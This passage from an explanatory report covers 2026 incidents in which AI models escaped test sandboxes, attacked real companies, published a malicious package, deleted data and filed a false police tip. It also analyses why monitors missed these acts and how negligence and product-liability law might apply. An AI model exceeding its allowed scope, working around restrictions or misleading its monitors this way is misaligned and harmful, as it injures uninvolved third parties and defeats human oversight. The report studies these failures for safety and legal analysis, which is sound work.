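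The 21% does not mean that the checks caused the other 79% to fail, because agents probably attract more interventions on tasks they would have failed anyway. The design also weakened the checks. The same model planned, acted and verified, and Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work more leniently in this arrangement. After three failed attempts at an action, the system let the last one through so that the run could continue. A bank would presumably stop there, which would prevent more violations but finish even fewer tasks.

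### The incidents of 2026

Most of the serious incidents that came to light in 2026 happened while companies or governments were testing models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the incident that prompted the search for others. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then got into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Beardslee's *Episode II* dates Hugging Face's own disclosure of an AI-driven intrusion to about two weeks before July 30, apparently several days before OpenAI's.

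| Incident | What failed | What could have stopped it | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models enter Hugging Face | The sandbox had an unknown flaw | A live monitor for escape attempts | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion in mid-July, and OpenAI disclosed its models' role on July 21 |
| Claude models break into outside systems in four incidents | A test environment had an open internet connection | A check of the connection beforehand, or a live monitor | Anthropic searched old transcripts in July and August and found cases dating back to April and January |
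| Claude Mythos 5 exceeds its task in UK government tests | The model ignored the intended limits, with internet access deliberately on | A live monitor that had been given those limits | The UK AI Security Institute observed it in its own tests and reported it on August 4 |
| Claude models work around limits on real websites | The models looked for another route when they should have stopped | Blocks on those routes, or a live monitor | Anthropic reported on October 9 what it had observed in tests and internal use |
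| A Claude model sends police a false tip on July 18 | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms | A block on submitting forms to live sites | Anthropic told the police on October 7, 81 days later |

Anthropic's four incidents all happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to break into a simulated computer and retrieve hidden data. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, had left it with access.

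- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour. One of them, a security company's scanner, leaked credentials that the model used to enter the company's database.
- **Claude Opus 4.7** failed to get the hidden data from its fictional target and then attacked a real company with a nearly identical name. It did this in four separate runs. In the most aggressive one it downloaded users' data and deleted an account.
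- **An internal research model** scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real, but in most of the researchers' replays it carried on.
- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The abort command did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times, then broke into a third party's machine and read one person's private information.

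### One layer where there should have been several

The open connection set off these incidents, but each also depended on other safeguards being missing or failing. Anthropic had switched off the filters that normally block hacking, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do. The prompts set no limits on which systems the models could attack. Nobody watched most of the runs live, and afterwards Anthropic generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic accepts that it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", namely the way its partner had set up the environment.

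From April, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new features, but in that effort it overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside firms. Anthropic had also been checking its training exercises, and during a month-long freeze it flagged more than 10% of them for faults such as broken tasks or rewards for cheating. But in some cases human reviewers dismissed an automated flag as a false alarm, and a flawed exercise stayed in use longer than it should have. Anthropic suspects that faults like these contributed to the incidents, though it has found no single cause.

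The remaining safeguard was the models' own judgment. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reasoned that everything around them was simulated. It withdrew that view in September. Researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of it as real. The researchers also replayed the moment before the model committed to the PyPI attack. When they added signs that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live stopped it from using the original route.

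A model's tendency to continue what it has started seems to be part of the explanation. In another set of replays, researchers reminded Mythos 5 that only systems named in the task were in scope. It stopped 90% of the time if the reminder came immediately before its next action and 40% if three of its own turns came in between. The failure formula for independent attempts fits agents poorly because an agent that has taken one wrong step is more likely to take another.

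Anthropic then tested whether safeguards it had not been using would have caught the first three incidents.

| Safeguard | Mythos 5 | Internal research model | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking filters from the public models | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| Check on each action in Claude Code | Denies 66% of actions | Denies 7% | Denies 55% |
| Later review of transcripts by another model | Flags about 1% of actions, so probably misses the incident | Catches it, but only because the model put the harm into words | Flags about 50% of actions during the attack |

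The filters did best, but they would have stopped any hacking exercise, even a harmless one, within the first few thousand words, which is why testers turn them off. The reviewer's failure on Mythos 5 is more troubling. The reviewer was given the model's chain of thought, which described everything as simulated, and accepted that description. When researchers removed the chain of thought, the reviewer flagged about half of the actions. A monitor can therefore repeat the error it is supposed to catch, even when its job differs from that of the model it monitors. Removing the chain of thought everywhere would not solve the problem, though, because the reviewer caught the research model's attack only from what that model wrote.

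Anthropic has since added a live monitor that blocks an action and ends the run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet. The company reports that the monitor reliably catches the behaviour in the incidents. But it built the monitor after the first incident came to light, so this result is weaker evidence than catching a previously unseen incident would be.

### Smaller failures on ordinary websites

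Anthropic believes misbehaviour as serious as the break-ins is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder misbehaviour in more ordinary work. Models used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on their own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal and attributes most cases to persistence, in which a model that cannot complete a task works around a restriction when it should stop.

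The false police tip came from an exercise in which Claude Haiku 4.5 invented and performed example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for tips. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the list did not mention forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page did not describe a suspect.

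Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators, so it did no known harm. The safeguard that worked was part of the police website and had nothing to do with AI. A more convincing tip might have got through. The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

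### Why the incidents do not give a failure rate

Dividing incidents by runs gives rates that differ by a factor of up to about 14 million across three sets of runs. Anthropic's first search covered 141,006 runs and found break-ins in six, or one in about 23,500. It later searched roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and confirmed seven runs with break-ins, or one in about 69 million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 UK test runs, or about one in five.

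The rates are calculated correctly, but most of the 481 million transcripts could never have contained a break-in. They include training exercises, logs and tests unrelated to hacking, and a first scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them. The UK figure has a much better denominator because every run used the same model on a hacking task with internet access. But there were only 43 runs, so sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. The model was also running without its usual filters, and the figure counts unsanctioned actions, which are a broader category than break-ins.

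These totals do not show how often a model breaks into a real system when it has an open connection and a task it cannot complete, because none of them is a count of the runs in which both conditions held. That rate is even harder to estimate for customers' use, since a developer would have to know how many of its customers' tasks had put a model in a comparable position.

The number of failures is uncertain too. The organisations that Anthropic managed to contact after its first search had not noticed the intrusions. That search also missed the January incident because it did not cover the right transcripts. The larger search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, but a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still have a 5% chance of finding all four. Anthropic also used Claude to read the transcripts that the first scan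 had flagged, and Mythos 5's reasoning had already misled one AI reviewer.

At least seven runs of Anthropic's own tests ended in break-ins, regardless of how many could have. A developer could estimate the total number of incidents by planting artificial ones among its transcripts and counting how many its search finds. If the search found 80 of 100 planted incidents, and these were as hard to spot as real ones, finding four real incidents would suggest that there were about five in all.

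## Is a developer negligent if harm happens despite reasonable safeguards?

A developer that took reasonable care is not negligent, even if its model then harms someone. A lawsuit would therefore depend largely on which safeguards were reasonable, and each side would cite test results and incident reports.

The answer matters a great deal in the United States, where the federal government is relying on lawsuits more than on new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is to make creators liable for what they build, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. The Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under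 existing law. (A tort is a wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the victim can sue.)

Negligence is mostly state law, and the details vary, but a plaintiff generally has to prove four elements:

- **Duty:** the defendant had a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid this kind of harm.
- **Breach:** the defendant took less care than a reasonable company would have taken.
- **Causation:** the lack of care led to the harm.
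- **Damage:** the plaintiff suffered a loss of a kind that the law compensates.

A plaintiff who fails on any one of them loses, so a developer with poor safeguards can still win.

### How much care is reasonable

The best-known test for breach comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor while nobody was on board. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, $B$, is less than the probability of an accident, $P$, multiplied by the loss it would cause, $L$:

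$$B < P \times L .$$

Juries decide what a reasonably careful person would have done, and they rarely use this arithmetic to do so. But AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) lists much the same factors for that decision: the foreseeable risks, the gravity of the harm and the burden of adequate safeguards.

Suppose a developer's system causes 40 harmful failures a year, each costing the victims an average of $400,000. A monitor would reduce that to 10 failures a year. Adding another layer to the monitor would prevent an average of 7.5 of those 10.

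| Safeguard | Yearly cost | Failures prevented | Harm prevented | Is omitting it negligent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor | $5 million | 30 | $12 million | Yes |
| Further layer | $8 million | 7.5 | $3 million | No |

A developer that installs the monitor but adds no further safeguards has taken reasonable care. Ten failures a year still happen, and their victims bear $4 million in uncompensated losses.

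The result depends on judging each safeguard by what it adds. Together, the two cost $13 million and prevent $15 million of harm, so a plaintiff might argue that a reasonable developer would have bought both. But the monitor provides most of that benefit, and the further layer costs more than it saves. Testing the further layer alone would also be misleading. If it stopped 30 of the original 40 failures, it would seem well worth $8 million, but only ten failures remain once the monitor is in place. If the two safeguards tend to miss the same cases, the further layer would prevent fewer than 7.5 of those ten.

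A few severe failures can reverse the answer. If one failure in 20 cost $20 million and the rest still cost $400,000 each, the average cost per failure would be $1.38 million. The further layer would then prevent about $10.4 million of harm, and omitting it would be negligent. A developer that counts failures without considering how severe they could be may therefore stop adding safeguards too early.

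The burden of a safeguard also includes the useful work it blocks. If the monitor stopped legitimate tasks worth $8 million a year, its total burden would be $13 million, slightly more than the harm it prevents. Ramakrishnan says one of the main advantages of negligence is that courts can consider public benefits that never appear in a developer's revenue. However, a careless developer can also use lost usefulness as an excuse, because it is easy to claim and hard to measure.

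### What published failures and competitors' defences prove

Negligence law expects a company to guard only against risks it knew about or should have known about. Reports of earlier failures make it harder for a company to claim it didn't know. In Johnson's *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (2026), the attorney Elimu Kajunju argues that only the first company whose agents hacked an outside system could say it did not know this might happen. Kajunju was discussing the federal hacking law, which requires proof of actual knowledge. The argument is stronger in a negligence case, where showing that the company should have known is enough.

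To establish breach, a plaintiff has to identify a precaution that was worth taking. Foreseeability alone is not enough, because every developer can foresee that its safeguards will sometimes fail. Specific reports help a plaintiff identify such a precaution more than general ones do. A statement that no model is fully resistant to jailbreaks gives a developer little idea of what to fix. Anthropic's disclosure that a model had sent police a false tip through a web form suggests an obvious precaution, which is to block agents under test from submitting forms on live websites. A developer's unpublished tests can also show what it knew.

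Competitors' safeguards are evidence that the developer could have used a better defence without undue burden. The victim of a cyberattack carried out with help from a jailbroken Grok 4.5 could point out that FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. The victim could add that FAR.AI's Minimal Standard relies only on publicly described defences. SpaceXAI might answer that its rivals' filters block too much legitimate programming, and the court would have to weigh that drawback.

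A developer can be negligent even if it followed common practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for losing two barges in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but Hand reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If other developers also ran hacking tests without live monitoring, that would help Anthropic defend its own lack of monitoring, but it would not prove that Anthropic took reasonable care.

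Companies' promises may also matter. On September 29, AI executives signed a White House document that sets out "layers of controls and audits" for companies to implement, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). President Trump called the commitment "morally binding", which suggests nobody can enforce it directly. A plaintiff could still offer it as evidence of what the signatories considered reasonable.

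Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose additional liability when a developer wrongfully causes a catastrophe. The developer could owe penalties or extra damages if it had omitted a specific precaution that at least one comparable developer used and that might plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. In that case, its officers and directors could also be personally liable. The rule would give companies a strong reason to keep up with the most careful competitor, though they might also copy precautions that do little good.

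### Whether the missing safeguard would have prevented the harm

To prove causation, a plaintiff ordinarily has to show that reasonable care would more likely than not have prevented the injury. The monitor in the example stops 30 out of 40 failures. If a developer omitted it, there is a 75% chance that it would have prevented a given victim's injury, which may be enough to prove causation.

When a developer omits a less effective safeguard, victims can be left without a remedy even if the omission was plainly careless. Suppose a $2 million filter would have prevented 16 of the 40 failures, or $6.4 million of harm. A reasonable developer would install it, but each victim could show only a 40% chance that it would have prevented their harm. Some states let patients recover for a lost chance in medical cases, and a court would have to decide whether to extend that rule to AI.

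Plaintiffs may sometimes do better with evidence about the particular failure. Developers can keep a full record of what an agent did and run the same situation again with a safeguard switched on. For example, Anthropic's tests suggest that the hacking filters it had switched off would have blocked three of the break-ins by its AI. But replays give only probabilities, because a model may act differently each time.

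### When someone else misuses the model

A criminal's decision to misuse a model does not automatically relieve its developer of responsibility. If a safeguard is meant to prevent a certain kind of misuse, a court can treat that misuse as a foreseeable result of leaving the safeguard out. The developer may do better to dispute causation by arguing that the attacker would have obtained the same help from another model, perhaps an open-weight one with no filters. This argument weakens as other developers improve their safeguards.

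Courts also limit the duty itself, because many ordinary businesses sell things that some customers will misuse. Ramakrishnan cites rulings that car dealers have no duty to check whether a buyer has a valid driving licence. Some people in the AI industry would extend this protection to all general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who argues that liability should attach only to specific applications.

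Ramakrishnan rejects a complete exemption as "doctrinally and normatively indefensible", but he does not say how far the duty should reach. The car dealer comparison suits a model that helps a fraudster write better emails, since that ability is useful to nearly everyone. The comparison is much weaker for a model that helps design a pathogen, because the danger is far greater and the leading developers already try to identify and refuse such requests.

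### Losses that negligence law does not cover

Negligence law protects people mainly against bodily injury and property damage. It covers purely financial loss and emotional harm only in narrow circumstances, yet a misbehaving agent is especially likely to cause these losses. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a far more expensive room than expected. In a more serious example from Ramakrishnan, a developer carelessly releases a sales agent that defrauds a customer. The developer would probably not be liable under existing negligence doctrine, because it had no duty to protect the customer from that kind of loss.

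This gap could decide a case about the break-ins of 2026. Checking the test environment's internet connection would have cost very little, so a plaintiff would have a strong argument that Anthropic breached its duty of care. But Ramakrishnan describes a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without destroying anything, which forces the company to spend heavily on investigating. He concludes that tort law offers no compensation for this. The company whose database Mythos 5 entered might therefore have no claim for the cost of its investigation. The run in which Opus 4.7 deleted an account might be different because it destroyed data.

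Criminal law also has a gap. The Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that reports of the Hugging Face incident would read like an indictment if "OpenAI employee" replaced "AI agent". But prosecutors have to prove that unauthorised access was intentional, and no human at OpenAI told the agents to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not rely on the current hacking law for such cases. Stanciuc reports that the law professor Gabriel Weil warned that an agent's conduct might be criminal if a person had done it, yet "no one could be liable under current law".

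Ramakrishnan would have courts narrow the gap by extending the developer's duty to include taking care not to release agents whose behaviour would amount to a serious wrong, such as fraud, if a human did the same. A plaintiff would still have to prove carelessness. He finds some support in *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), in which New York's highest court allowed a claim against an investment bank over financial losses from an employee's fraud. The court stressed that the bank knew or should have known that this employee posed a special risk. Tests that reveal deceptive tendencies in a model could give its developer similar notice.

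He deliberately avoids a broader duty to prevent every kind of emotional or financial harm. Such a duty might, for example, make OpenAI liable to people who grieved when it withdrew its GPT-4o model.

### When a model's behaviour is itself evidence of carelessness

Even a plaintiff with a good case may struggle to prove what a developer did wrong, because the evidence is technical and mostly held by the developer. Ramakrishnan adds that many of the experts who could explain it used to work for the leading AI companies, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to models. He expects that victims of egregious behaviour would usually find enough evidence of negligence, but the expense could deter them from suing or push them to settle for too little.

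His proposed remedy is a malfunction doctrine. Normally, a judge can end a case before it reaches the jury if the plaintiff has no evidence of breach. Under the doctrine, proof that the model clearly malfunctioned would be enough to reach the jury. The jury could then find the developer negligent without expert testimony or further evidence of carelessness, but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care.

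Ramakrishnan considers several definitions of a malfunction: the model does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, violates a clear expectation of safety, or acts against the developer's specific intentions. In one of his examples, a chatbot endorses a psychotic user's delusion that his mother is plotting to kill him, and the user then kills her. A lawsuit against OpenAI makes similar allegations.

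The idea builds on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), an existing rule that lets a jury infer negligence from the kind of accident that ordinarily happens because someone was careless. But careful developers' models also malfunction, which can make the inference unreliable. Suppose careful developers have ten malfunctions a year each and careless ones have 40, as in the example with and without the monitor. If half of all developers are careless, they account for 80% of malfunctions, so the inference is reasonable. If only one in five is careless, the share falls to 50%, and a malfunction alone does not show that the developer was more likely than not careless.

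The doctrine is therefore easier to justify as a way of getting the facts in front of a jury than as proof of fault. A careful developer could answer with evidence of its safeguards and measured failure rate. The stronger version would be harder on that developer, who would lose whenever the evidence was evenly balanced.

### The case for negligence, and the harm that care cannot prevent

Ramakrishnan defends negligence as the main basis for AI liability because it can cover every way a developer might carelessly injure someone, whether by selling a model, using it internally, publishing its weights or failing to protect them from theft. Most of the serious incidents of 2026 happened during testing, so rules that apply only to products on sale might have missed them. He also argues that stricter rules could discourage developers from offering useful capabilities. But he thinks courts need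 to change the doctrine in the ways described above, and that liability cannot replace government oversight before harm occurs.

None of those changes would compensate the last ten victims in the worked example. The malfunction doctrine might get their case to a jury, but a jury that understood the evidence and applied the law correctly would find for the developer. Donald Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* suggests that negligence may not be an adequate framework if reasonable care in using AI agents cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Third parties have an especially strong complaint. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company because the company's name resembled that of a fictional target, though the company had no part in the test and gained nothing from it.

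The objection is more serious when reasonable care prevents less harm. If the best affordable safeguards reduce 40 failures to 10, negligence liability gives developers a reason to prevent most of the harm. If those safeguards could only reduce 40 failures to 35, the victims of those 35 would go uncompensated even if every developer took reasonable care. The standard of care also rises as safeguards improve. If the further layer's price fell from $8 million to $2 million, a developer would be negligent to omit it.

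### California's AB 316

In California, a developer cannot avoid the negligence inquiry by arguing that its model acted on its own. Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI from asserting as a defence that the AI autonomously caused the alleged harm, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The law covers deployers as well as developers.

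California's ban on the autonomous AI defence leaves other defences in place, so a defendant can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or someone else's partial fault. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence the bill would affect. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense* describes the ban as "narrow but targeted".

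AB 316 creates no new liability. The plaintiff still has to prove the ordinary elements of negligence, and the victims of the last ten failures would be no better off in California than elsewhere. The law bars a developer from arguing that it isn't responsible because the agent chose to act, but apparently still allows it to argue that it took every reasonable precaution and that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments may rest on much of the same evidence, and courts will have to decide how to distinguish them.

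### The Hawley–Murphy bill

The AI Agent Accountability Act addresses hacking specifically. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced it on October 1, 2026. Graham (2026) reported that day, in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, that they had introduced it. It was still a proposal when Stanciuc wrote about it on October 10.

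According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, the bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, in three ways:

- **Operators** would face criminal and civil liability if they knew that their agent would recklessly cause damage or loss by hacking.
- **Developers** would face both kinds of liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards against hacking in place and knew, or should have known, that their agent was capable of it.
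- **The US attorney general and state attorneys general** could bring cases against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences under the act.

The test for developers closely resembles negligence. Leading developers publish their models' scores on hacking tests, so they could hardly deny knowing what the models can do. Most disputes would therefore be about whether the safeguards were reasonable. Unusually, the same test could also lead to a criminal conviction, and Murphy has said executives could go to prison. Two days before the announcement, Hawley spoke of making AI firms liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call. That standard is more lenient, because recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, which is harder to prove than a failure to take reasonable care.

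The bill could help victims whose losses ordinary negligence law doesn't cover. The cost of investigating and repairing a break-in already counts as a loss under the hacking law, so a company like the one Mythos 5 entered might recover that cost. It would still have to show that the developer's safeguards were unreasonable. If they were reasonable, the developer would not be liable under this test, and the company would bear the cost unless someone else was at fault.

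## Is an AI system with a known failure rate a defective product?

A victim who cannot prove that a developer was careless may still be able to prove that its product was defective. Product liability depends mainly on what a company sold, so in principle it could compensate the last ten victims in the earlier example, whom reasonable care would not have protected. The outcome depends on what kind of defect a rare harmful answer is.

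### Three kinds of defect

Courts in many US states draw on the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It describes three kinds of defect:

- **Manufacturing defect:** an item departs from its intended design. The maker is liable even if it took all possible care.
- **Design defect:** a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without it.
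- **Warning defect:** reasonable instructions or warnings would have reduced a foreseeable risk, and the product is not reasonably safe without them.

The classic example of a manufacturing defect is a flawed bottle. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a bottle exploded in a waitress's hand, and one of the California judges, Roger Traynor, argued that the bottler should pay whether or not anyone had been careless. His view later became the general rule in the United States. Suppose a well-run factory ships one flawed bottle in a million. The bottler knows the rate but cannot tell which bottle will explode. It still has to pay the injured customer. If the average injury costs $50,000, adding five cents to the price of every bottle covers the expense.

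A low, well-measured failure rate is therefore not a defence to a manufacturing claim, but it can be part of a good defence to a design claim. In the earlier example, the only safeguard worth its price is a monitor that cuts harmful failures from 40 to 10 a year.

| Kind of defect | What a developer without the monitor pays for | What a developer with the monitor pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | All 40 failures | All 10 failures |
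| Design | Up to 40 failures | None |
| Warning | Failures that a better warning would have prevented | Failures that a better warning would have prevented |

All 40 victims may win a design claim against the developer that didn't use the monitor, because the monitor would have had a 75% chance of helping each of them.

### A flawed bottle, or the expected output of a design?

A plaintiff could argue that a harmful answer is like the exploding bottle. The developer trained the model to refuse and published a policy promising refusals, but in this one case the model answered. The user could not inspect the answer beforehand, and the developer can spread the cost of the harm over millions of customers.

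The comparison is weak because an AI service has no equivalent of the flawed bottle. That bottle differs physically from the others, and an inspector with the blueprint could in principle find the crack, but every user of an AI service gets answers from the same weights and filters. In Angell and colleagues' experiment, the models did not change between refusing a request and giving a harmful answer to it. Unlike a bottle made exactly to specification, which does not explode in normal use, a model built exactly as planned may still give a harmful answer once in a million requests. The published policy is closer to an aim than to a blueprint, and a carmaker's aim of making brakes that never fail does not turn a weak brake design into a manufacturing defect.

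A rare harmful answer is therefore better understood as a result of the design. AI services can still have manufacturing defects. If a configuration error left one server running without its output filter, that server's answers would depart from the intended design, and the developer, however careful, would be liable for the harm they caused.

Two proposed laws address AI behavior that the developer did not intend or foresee. The *AI LEAD Act*, a US Senate bill, defines a system's design to include the usual result of the intended development process, even "unexpected skills or behaviors that appear in the covered product". A harmful tendency that nobody at the company wanted would thus be part of the design. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* is a model bill for US states that Tsalidis drafted for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. It would treat harmful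 outputs as the model's product even if nobody foresaw them. But it keeps the existing tests for a defect, so a plaintiff would still have to show that the model was defective.

### Comparing one design with another

In a design defect claim, courts compare the product's failure rate with that of an alternative design. A model that fails once in a million requests may be defective if an affordable filter would have cut that to once in ten million, while one that fails once in a thousand may not be if nobody knows how to do better. Courts weigh the alternative's cost and lost usefulness against the harm it would prevent, much as they do under the Hand formula for negligence. Where the law requires plaintiffs to show an alternative design, a developer that defeats a negligence claim will usually defeat a design claim too.

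UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* notes a debate over whether average performance, inherent risk or user control should define a defect in an AI system. Average performance is a poor test by itself. Suppose a medical chatbot makes half as many dangerous errors as a typical doctor, but most of its errors involve one drug, and a simple list of drug interactions would catch them. Leaving out the list would be hard to defend despite the chatbot's excellent average.

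Some states make a design defect easier to prove. Since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a plaintiff in California can win by showing that a product did not perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect, without proposing an alternative design. A plaintiff can instead show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

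Consumers may well expect that a chatbot will never encourage a child to commit suicide, even though few have any expectation about failures per million requests. A jury applying the consumer expectations test could therefore find a defect even if the failure rate were tiny and nobody could have lowered it. California's courts limit the test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience, so it would probably be less useful to someone suing because an AI agent misread an ambiguous instruction.

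### Warnings, and Google's AI summaries

A general notice that a chatbot can make mistakes gives users little to act on, because they still do not know which answers to doubt. A warning that safeguards become less reliable after hours of conversation would be more useful, particularly to a parent. Under the third *Restatement*, even a good warning is no substitute for a reasonably safe design. A warning also does nothing for a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks.

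In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries it shows with its search results. According to Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), the defence was that users can check the information themselves and generally know not to trust AI output blindly. The court rejected this argument because it regarded the summaries as an expression of the company's own business. The ruling treats the summaries as Google's own words and does not ask whether they are a defective product. It may not stand, since Schneier discusses what will follow "if" it holds.

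The court's answer is especially persuasive when a summary harms the person it describes, because that person cannot make everyone else check it. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, is suing Google in Ontario over a summary that falsely identified him as a sex offender.

Under a rule like the German one, the number of failures matters more than the rate. Schneier estimates 16,000 erroneous summaries a second from an error rate of about 10% and five trillion searches a year. The figure is too high if some searches produce no summary, and he accepts that most errors are harmless. But even if Google cut the error rate a thousandfold, it would still publish 16 erroneous summaries a second by the same arithmetic.

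### Are AI systems like medicines?

US law has a rule for useful products that nobody can make completely safe. The second *Restatement of Torts* (1965) calls them unavoidably unsafe. Its main example is the rabies vaccine of the time, which could have severe side effects but protected people from a disease that was almost always fatal. Such a product is not defective if the maker prepares it properly and gives proper warnings.

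A developer could compare its last ten failures to the side effects of a drug or vaccine. The comparison has some force, because both kinds of product can do a great deal of good and current science cannot eliminate the harm from either. But the rule covers only unavoidable risks, so it would not protect a developer that left out an affordable safeguard its competitors use. Patients also have a doctor to weigh the risks for them and a regulator that has examined trials of the drug, while most chatbot users have neither. And a person who takes a vaccine gets its protection in return for the risk, whereas the company that Opus 4.7 attacked got no such benefit.

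The medicines rule would change little in states that require plaintiffs to show an alternative design, because a developer whose failures are unavoidable should win there without it. It would matter most where a plaintiff can rely on consumers' expectations alone. Courts have applied the rule mainly to drugs, vaccines and medical devices, and they would have to extend it well beyond those products to cover a chatbot that anyone can use without a prescription.

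### *Garcia*: is a chatbot a product at all?

These rules apply only if a court treats the AI system as a product, a word that traditionally means physical goods. The leading ruling on chatbots concerns Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. For months he had talked to chatbots that imitated *Game of Thrones* characters, on an app made by Character Technologies. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google.

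In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida allowed most of the plaintiff's claims to continue. Courts generally do not treat ideas, words or images as products, and earlier plaintiffs had lost cases that blamed violence on the content of video games. But a Florida trial court had treated Lyft's app as a product when a plaintiff claimed that its design had distracted a driver and caused a crash. The *Garcia* court made the same distinction, treating the Character.AI app as a product for claims arising from defects in the app, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

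Garcia's complaint made both kinds of allegation. She objected to what the chatbots said about sex and suicide. She also objected that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human mannerisms. The district court accepted that the conversations may have caused the harm, but reasoned that the alleged design defects had made those conversations possible.

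This gives plaintiffs a reason to attack a missing safeguard rather than the harmful answer, because the answer looks like expression and the lack of a filter that would have stopped it looks like design. The plaintiff must then meet the test for a design defect. A rare failure is not enough under that test unless the plaintiff also shows that a better alternative design existed or that the product was less safe than consumers would expect.

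The court also allowed a claim for failure to warn, because Garcia said she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Under Florida law, such a claim fails if the plaintiff did not read the product's warning or already knew the risks. The court did not require her to show a history of heeding warnings.

The ruling is weaker evidence of how such cases will end than its fame suggests. The judge had to assume at that early stage that Garcia's allegations were true, and she declined to decide yet whether the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. Goldman suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early wins like this one may offer plaintiffs "false hope".

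No jury tested the allegations. Fortune (2026) reports that in January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed in principle to settle this case and several others, without disclosing the terms or admitting liability in the court filings. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case for good cause.

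### *Raine* and the long conversation

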